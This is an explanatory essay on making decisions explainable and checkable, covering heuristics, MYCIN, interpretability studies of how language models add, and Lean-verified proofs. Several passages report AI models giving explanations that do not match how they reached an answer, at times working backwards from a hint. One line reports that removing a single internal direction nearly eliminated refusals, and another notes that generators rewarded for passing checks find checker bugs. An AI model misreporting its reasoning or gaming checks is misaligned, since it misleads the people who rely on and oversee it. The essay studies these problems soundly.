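Doctors at a Michigan hospital were sending about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, including many who didn't need it. For *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (1997), Lee Green and David Mehr gave them a chart of about fifty probabilities and a calculator programmed with a statistical formula. The doctors' decisions improved, and the improvement lasted after Green and Mehr took the chart away. The doctors can't have memorised fifty probabilities, so they had presumably learned which facts mattered.

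That suggested a simpler kind of rule, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a fast-and-frugal tree. It consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, any of which can settle the decision.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the heart trace show a certain change (in the "ST segment")? | Coronary care | Next question |
| Is chest pain the main complaint? | Next question | Ordinary bed |
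| Is any other listed warning sign present, such as a past heart attack? | Coronary care | Ordinary bed |

Gigerenzer reports that the tree classified patients more accurately than either the doctors' unaided judgement or the formula. The sample had fewer than a hundred patients, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere. The tree is a heuristic, since a patient can answer "no" to the first two questions and still be having a heart attack, but its decisions are very easy to explain. A patient sent to an ordinary bed can learn which answers led to that decision and which different answer would have changed it.

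*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) made a larger comparison, on 20 real datasets, between multiple regression, which weighs all the facts together, and take-the-best, a close relative of these trees. To guess which of two cities has more homelessness, for example, take-the-best uses the most informative fact that differs between them and ignores the rest. On the data used to fit the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 facts and regression used 7.7. Regression had fitted chance patterns in the original data that didn't recur. Most of the datasets were small, which favours simple rules. With millions of examples, a complex model usually predicts better, and an organisation may then have to choose between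 accuracy and a rule that people can read.

### Rule traces in expert systems

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules that specialists helped write. One of them concluded that a bacterium was probably *Bacteroides* if the patient had a certain type of blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. Its "certainty factor" was 0.7. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. The rules' factors were experts' judgements of how strong the evidence was, and nobody had proved that combining them this way gives correct probabilities.

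MYCIN could show doctors the rules behind its questions and conclusions. When the program prompted for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. After the program reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. Such a rule trace is faithful because the program prints the same rules that it ran. MYCIN's advice was also good for its time. In a 1979 trial, eight specialists who didn't know where each recommendation came from rated 65% of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

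William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students, found that a faithful trace could still leave them puzzled. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he discusses a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but this fact was nowhere in the program, so the trace could only repeat the rule. The order of a rule's conditions could also have an unstated reason. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but a student reading the trace might look for a medical reason. As with the age limits in the French system for allocating hearts, someone has to write down the reasons for a rule separately.

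### How language models add

A language model learns its rules in training and has no explicit list of them. Addition is a good task for studying these rules because anyone can check the answer and most people know an algorithm for it, the column method with carrying taught at school.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four public language models, including two versions of Llama 3. The models had to answer short arithmetic problems without writing out any steps. The researchers used activation patching to find which components of the network mattered. For example, they gave a model "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with what it had produced for "21 + 17 =". If the model then favoured 158 less and 38 more, that component had helped to produce the answer.

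In the smaller Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, the researchers kept a small part of the network and replaced the activity of everything else with its average. The part they kept still accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer. They also studied individual neurons, the small units that each compute one number from their inputs, and found that about 200 in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough.

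Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 160. Then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. The team matched 91% of the top neurons to simple patterns like these. A neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly fitted the pattern. The team called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

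To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This explains the errors in general, but a person couldn't use it to spot the next one.

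Two years later, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result for a newer version of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 back into February. It uses the same machinery for weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums.

Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives a plainer account of how the model adds in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, like the hands of several clocks. Each circle records the remainder after dividing by a particular number, such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. To add 6 and 8, the model adds the remainders on each circle separately.

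| Circle | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

If every position were exact, this would be an algorithm for any sum below 100, because adding remainders always gives the remainder of the sum. But positions on the large circles are rather imprecise. The small circles seem to help by separating neighbours such as 16, which is even, and 17, which is odd. The model got about 95% of ordinary additions right, so its method doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even though it resembles one that would.

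The evidence again came from intervening in the network. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer, that do the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%. When the team copied the internal sum from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition, the model often answered 14 and sometimes 114, which has the same position as 14 on every one of these circles.

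The same technique can explain individual mistakes. The model gave the wrong month for some long intervals, such as twenty months after October. When the team copied the internal sum from these failed questions into an addition problem, the model gave the correct number in 63% of the trials. In those cases it had added correctly but made a mistake when converting the number into a month, so an engineer would know which stage to repair.

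The account covers only one model, and the team didn't study how later layers turn 14 into February. Goodfire itself calls the account incomplete because, to change the answer by moving the positions on the circles, the team had to make the signal many times stronger than it normally is.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), a third group, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, tested whether the neurons in the bag of heuristics also work when a problem is written in words or computer code. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, short stories and lines of Python. Some of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired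 more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

This supports the idea of a common mechanism, but the copied activity came from a run that had already found the answer, so the neurons might partly carry the answer rather than compute it. The rules they seem to follow were also less stable than the neurons. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model received exactly the same labels in all three formats, though the labels overlapped much more than expected by chance.

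The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. In the first account, a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 4 is a simple pattern rule, while in the second it is one of several neurons that together mark a position on the circle for 10. When Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared addition neurons for problems written in symbols, they applied a label for remainders of the result 596 times and a label for ranges of the result 387 times. Both kinds of neuron are clearly present. They may work in sequence, with one layer adding the remainders and later layers using many small rules to turn the sum into an answer, but Feucht and colleagues left the later stage for future work.

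The disagreement is about whether the neurons work independently. If each follows its own rule, switching off the one for sums ending in 4 should mainly harm sums that end in 4. If the neurons jointly mark a position on a circle, losing one should shift the position for other sums too, and the wrong answers should be neighbours of the right ones. Nikankin and colleagues found damage concentrated on the matching problems, which fits separate rules. Feucht and colleagues found that switching off the two neurons that track odd and even moved probability to neighbouring answers, which fits a shared circle. Deciding between the accounts would require using both to predict the errors from switching off the same neurons in the same model, including on sums that neither group used to develop its account.

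### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

An explanation of one network may not fit another network that makes the same decisions. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 small networks trained to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units in each network that held the odd-or-even information. To test a set, they copied its activity from a run on one string into a run on another, and checked whether the output now followed the first string. They counted a set as sufficient if this worked more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

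Language models differed in the same way. Three models from one family named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters relied on two attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each needed three. Another model, measured with a slightly stricter threshold, went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. So an explanation that was right when an auditor checked it may be wrong after an update, even if the system's test scores haven't changed.

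Sometimes no amount of testing from outside can show which mechanism a system uses. Researchers built two tiny systems, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond identically to every input after a set delay. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay could never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

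They also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let D be the average information each trial gives for telling the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If D is zero, as with the two tiny systems, no experiment of that kind can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that accepts a false claim with probability at most α needs at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average. With α = 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so if each trial gives 0.01 units of information, the test needs an average of at least about 300 trials. The number rises steeply when a claim is only just true. If the threshold is 90%, the claim takes about four times as many trials to establish for a set of heads that works 92% of the time as for one that works 94% of the time.

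The team tried this on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough", using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The test had at most a 5% chance of certifying a claim if it was false. The more common practice is to run one batch of prompts and read off the result. With 100 prompts, this accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

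One certified claim concerned safety. In five models, removing a single direction of internal activity (one pattern across many neurons) cut refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. An auditor who knew only the refusal rate would not have known that it depended on a single direction. These certificates establish which parts of a model a decision depends on for a stated population of prompts. People still have to work out what those parts do, which is what the researchers who studied addition disagree about.

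### Self-reports by people and language models

Most users will never look inside a network. They ask the language model why it gave an answer, and its fluent explanation may not match what the network did. The best-known example is an addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at about 92, and another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

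Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Its explanation therefore correctly justified the answer, 95, but was wrong about how the model found it. This may not matter to a user who only wants to check the sum, but an engineer who relied on the explanation to fix a mistake would look for a carrying step that the researchers found no sign of. The evidence is limited, because the researchers' method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

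People do much the same. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgements by thinking of a plausible reason, and that an outsider would guess much the same one. Later psychologists, including Simon, replied that people can report quite accurately on thoughts they are attending to, such as the steps of a sum. The two views are compatible if the shoppers chose quickly and people work out sums deliberately.

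Something similar may apply to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as most leading models now do. The written steps can be part of the process, since the model uses them as input when it continues, but they can also be made up. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found signs of the stated steps inside the network. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning sometimes included a calculation of which they found no trace. When they supplied a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

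### When self-reports become faithful

Researchers can test a self-report well only if they know the true reasons for the decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) set the reasons themselves by inventing 100 characters and giving each one random preferences, for example about the price, noise and size of a washing machine. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose as each character would, without stating the preferences. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight it gave to each feature and compared its answers with the weights inferred from its choices.

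After 1,000 training steps, the model already chose well. Its inferred weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Over the same period, the learned preferences seemed to move to earlier layers of the network, where the parts that produce the report could perhaps use them. A 14-billion-parameter model didn't learn to report its weights reliably when the team trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

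A model's report of how it chose can match its choices without having the same cause, as when someone guesses their own motives correctly. Atkinson and colleagues therefore measured how far choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the network. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the average was 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't yet show whether a particular model's report is faithful. The preferences were also far simpler than most real reasons, each consisting of weights for five features.

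Developers can also train models to explain themselves. But training changes the model, so it may learn to describe how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to report whether its answer would change without the hint, using examples of its behaviour from before the training. In test cases where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about people's stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

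This worked only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. Guo and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity at many points and found that changes which affected the answer usually affected the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the constraint.

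Without such training, models can be very poor at reporting on their own internal activity. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight openly available models and asked them whether anything had changed. He also asked the same questions in runs where he had altered nothing, so that a model couldn't score well by always answering yes. The models scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple formula applied to the activity of two of the models could detect the change with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was present in their activity. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

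The three results are fairly consistent. Ferrara tested models of up to 15 billion parameters on an artificial disturbance that their ordinary training hadn't taught them to report. The other two groups studied decisions the models had learned to make or explain. It seems that a model can learn to report faithfully on a particular kind of decision, but an assessor shouldn't assume that it has, or that the skill extends to other kinds.

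Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more sceptical. They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to produce reasons their users will like. They also criticise the usual tests of faithfulness. One test removes the words the model gave as its reason and checks whether the answer changes. But a model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or keep it because it can produce the answer without those words.

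Herrewijnen and colleagues' first argument now looks too strong, since in the experiments with characters and hints the reports drew on some of the same internal activity as the decisions. Their practical warning that a convincing explanation can make an error harder to catch is still sound. They cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. They suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. For example, a doctor could check the evidence a model lists for a diagnosis without assuming that the evidence led the model to that diagnosis.

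### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it can't describe its ideas in words. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to people. They started with positions in which AlphaZero's search had rated one line of play much higher than another. They then looked for directions in the network's internal activity along which the better line consistently scored higher. Each direction was a candidate concept, something the network detected in the better line but not in the worse one.

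Most candidates were useless for teaching, so the team applied two filters. First, they took a copy of the network that didn't yet know the concept and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept only if this training helped the copy choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. Second, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of strong human players and kept the concepts that seemed new to people.

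Four leading grandmasters first tried puzzles built around the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first. Nobody gave them definitions, so they had to learn each concept from examples, which is also how chess masters acquire intuition, according to Simon.

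The experiment had only four players and no comparison group that practised on similar puzzles without the concepts, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, and the experiment didn't test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games. We also can't be sure that they learned the concept the network uses. A player and a program can choose the same move by different means, as with the 30 networks that all tracked odd and even perfectly, and the researchers could look inside only the program.

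## Using a heuristic to find answers and an algorithm to check them

Some decision systems use a heuristic to propose an answer and a separate checker to accept or reject it. The lock on a safe checks a burglar's guess in the same way, because it opens only for the correct combination, even if the burglar just tried the owner's birthday. Since people use only the answers that the checker has accepted, they can rely on an answer without knowing how the heuristic found it.

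Someone first specifies exactly what counts as a correct answer. The generator, which may be a language model, a search program or a person guessing, produces a candidate, and the checker compares it with the specification. If the candidate fails, the generator tries again, often using the checker's error message, until a candidate passes or time runs out. If the checker works, the system is sound but not complete, like the Logic Theorist. This means it gives no wrong answers but may give no answer at all.

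Suppose a generator is right in 2% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is about 87%, and the checker will identify any that are.

The checker has to be very good, though. Suppose it accepts one in every 1,000 bad answers. If 2,000 of 100,000 candidates are good, about 98 bad ones will pass along with them, so nearly 5% of the accepted answers will be wrong. On a harder problem, where the generator is right once in 10,000 attempts, about 10 good answers and 100 bad ones will pass, so most of the accepted answers will be wrong.

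The design also needs a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. A certificate, such as the dispatcher's list of prices or a mathematical proof, makes an answer easier to check.

### What a Lean proof is

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

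The part before `:=` is the claim that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from Lean's library. If the writer cited a theorem about moving brackets instead, Lean would reject the line.

A small program called the kernel decides whether to accept a proof. It checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Because the kernel checks only the finished proof, the proof can come from anywhere, including a language model's guess. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs in *Lean*, their notes from an MIT lecture.

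How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to trick the system. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious group. It recommends these checks, in increasing order of strictness:

| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
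| See whether Lean accepts the theorem | A gap or error in this proof |
| List the axioms the proof depends on | A gap in an earlier theorem, or an extra assumption |
| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Code that added a theorem without a proper check |
| Write the statement separately, build the proof in isolation, and use a second checker | Deliberate deception, or a bug in only one of the checkers |

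The second check matters because Lean lets a writer put `sorry` in place of a missing proof and carry on. A theorem that relies on an unfinished one can look complete until someone lists the axioms it depends on.

Even after the strictest check, people have to trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that the isolation and comparison software works, and that no bug affects all the checkers at once. A person also has to judge whether the statement written in Lean means what the paper claims, because the kernel can check only that the proof establishes the statement as written.

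### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

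The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it sounds, because a single mistake caused all three failures, and a mistake placed at random would have had about a 55% chance of landing in a paper without code. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean's kernel examines every step, so a proof that depends on a wrong sign shouldn't pass.

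OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some to repair proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified results first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the papers that Lean hasn't verified.

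Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company says there are thousands. The list would help show how often the generator succeeds, which nobody can learn from the accepted proofs alone.

Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. An assessor who hears that a result "is checked in Lean" should ask to see the exact statement that Lean's kernel accepted.

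### Long proofs and long statements

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and released it only as Lean code. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* gives its size as 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files.

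Within a day, the organisations that coordinate Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. They had checked that the code compiled and proved the correct hypothesis, and had run independent checkers on it, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Checking the statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained an expert-reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

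Other statements are much harder to check. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a type of algebraic structure. To know what the theorem means, a person has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which aren't in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a wrong definition would quite likely have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

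Checking a long proof therefore takes mostly computer time, but an expert has to read a long statement to check it. A few thousand lines of unread definitions would leave more doubt about what Alpöge proved than the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof do.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

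HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews, recorded before Alpöge's announcement, about proofs that people cannot understand. Jordan Ellenberg would not personally count an enormous, unreadable Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, would consider it a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could divide it up and study the parts. Daniel Litt distinguished a badly explained proof from one too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime. Mathematicians could work on the first kind with help from AI, but the second would do little more than strengthen their confidence in something most already believed.

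De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. By that definition the Lean code isn't a proof, but the hypothesis is no less certain. Hundreds or thousands of papers assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and their results no longer depend on an unproved assumption, whether or not anyone can follow the argument.

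Formally checking a proof is more valuable when there was more doubt about the result. In September 2026 Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as impressive but probably of little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. The paper contrasts it with OpenAI's solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean code mattered a great deal because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

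The written proof may also fail to explain why the checked proof works. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes code and the paper don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 similarly didn't match the method it had used.

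People sometimes understand a proof only after it has been found. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

### Heuristics written as program code

A language model can also write a heuristic as ordinary program code, which a conventional solver then runs. The planning systems of Corrêa and colleagues, and later LeanPlan, worked this way. People can read the code, test it, keep it unchanged and use it without the language model.

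An early success was FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023. One problem they applied it to extends a question about the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The deck has 81 cards, and the largest collection with no set has 20. Mathematicians ask how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features.

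In FunSearch, a language model wrote short functions that gave every card a priority. A fixed program went through the cards from highest to lowest priority and added each one unless it would complete a set, so the collection was valid however bad the function was. FunSearch scored each function by the size of its collection and showed the best ones to the language model, which wrote variations on them. Among the 6,561 cards with eight features, FunSearch found a collection of 512. The largest known before had 496. Anyone can check that the 512 cards contain no set, but the check doesn't show that a collection of 513 is impossible.

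FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into boxes as they arrive. One rule puts an item in a nearly full box only if it fits very tightly, and otherwise puts it in a box that will have more room left for later items. On test problems, it needed fewer boxes than the standard rules. A program can check that no box is overfull, but the evidence that the rule saves boxes comes from those tests.

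Satisfiability solvers are complete solvers for constraints written in logic. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), Cunxi Yu and colleagues at Nvidia used language models to rewrite entire solvers, with tens of thousands of lines of code. The new versions beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 international competition. This use is riskier than FunSearch, where a bad priority function only makes the collection smaller, because a bad change to a solver can make its answers wrong. The team therefore checked the answers as well as the speed. A program tested any solution a solver found against the constraints, and a solver that reported that no solution existed had to supply a proof.

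### Checking an aircraft controller in advance

A system that steers an aircraft can't keep generating answers until one passes a check, so engineers can try to prove, before it flies, that its controller behaves safely for every input in some range. The best-studied case is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of other aircraft and advise how to avoid them, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

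The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X looks up its advice in a huge table. Engineers computed the table by minimising the expected penalty for collisions and unnecessary alerts in a mathematical model of how aircraft move. The advice is therefore optimal for that model and those penalties, but this doesn't establish that it prevents collisions in the air.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues examined this question in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each kind of advice, such as an instruction to climb, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it would avoid a collision, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They then compared the results with the actual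 table and found cases where its advice wasn't safe by their theorem. The proof assumed that the other aircraft would keep flying in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot would follow the advice.

Engineers also tried to compress the table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced about two gigabytes of data with 45 small neural networks that took up less than three megabytes. Each network took five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scored five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

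A neural network might give bad advice on an input that falls between the cases anyone has tested. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues built a solver to look for such inputs. Each of a network's 300 internal units outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. For any given combination of units that output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can handle. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to try one by one, so the solver splits the problem into cases only where it has to and rules out large groups of combinations together.

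One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns another aircraft that is almost straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and approaching fast. They proved that none of the 42 networks they tried ever selects "clear of conflict" in this situation. The proof covers every combination of inputs in the range, which no number of test flights could do. For some other properties, the solver either found an input that violated the property or ran out of time.

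But the range is narrow. At the speeds in the property, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet a second, so they cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds. The property also concerns only one piece of advice, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series, and each piece changes the situation for the next.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed complete encounters between two aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every instruction immediately, and another aircraft that only flies straight. Even under these favourable conditions, they found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. A controller can therefore pass a list of proved properties and still fail at the job it was built for. The result doesn't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe,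 because the networks came from an early prototype.

### How checked systems fail

The specification may be wrong. In Buzzard's example, someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more, but forgets to exclude zero. In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People soon notice this mistake because nobody can prove the statement.

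A formal statement that is true but differs from the intended one is more dangerous than a false one, because it can be proved. If a typing error requires n to be both above 2 and below 2, the statement is true because it covers no cases, and Lean will accept a very short proof. A surprisingly easy proof is one warning sign. A reviewer can also ask for an example that meets all the conditions. *Adversarial inputs*, part of a guide to Lean's type checking, warns that someone could deliberately mislead readers by changing a definition so deep in the code that a referee is unlikely to look at it.

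The checker may have a bug. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and it contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

The proof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, as Leonardo de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which anything follows. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

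Kumar's proof also got past the second checker, nanoda, which is the main independent one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for using several checkers, that they are unlikely to share a bug. These two didn't share one, but the proof exploited a different bug in a week-old version of nanoda, which its developers had already fixed. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, provided that people keep both up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three more kernel bugs that people found through adversarial testing with AI and fixed by September.

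An honest mathematician was unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident, because doing so took unusual code that sent a definition directly to the kernel. A generator that makes millions of attempts and is rewarded for whatever passes the check is much more likely to find such a flaw. Checkers for neural networks have a similar weakness. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can make a network fail on inputs for which a verifier has certified it.

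The property being checked may be too weak to matter. For example, a lending program that rejects everybody provably never approves an applicant under 18. An assessor can spot this kind of failure by imagining the most useless system that would pass the check.

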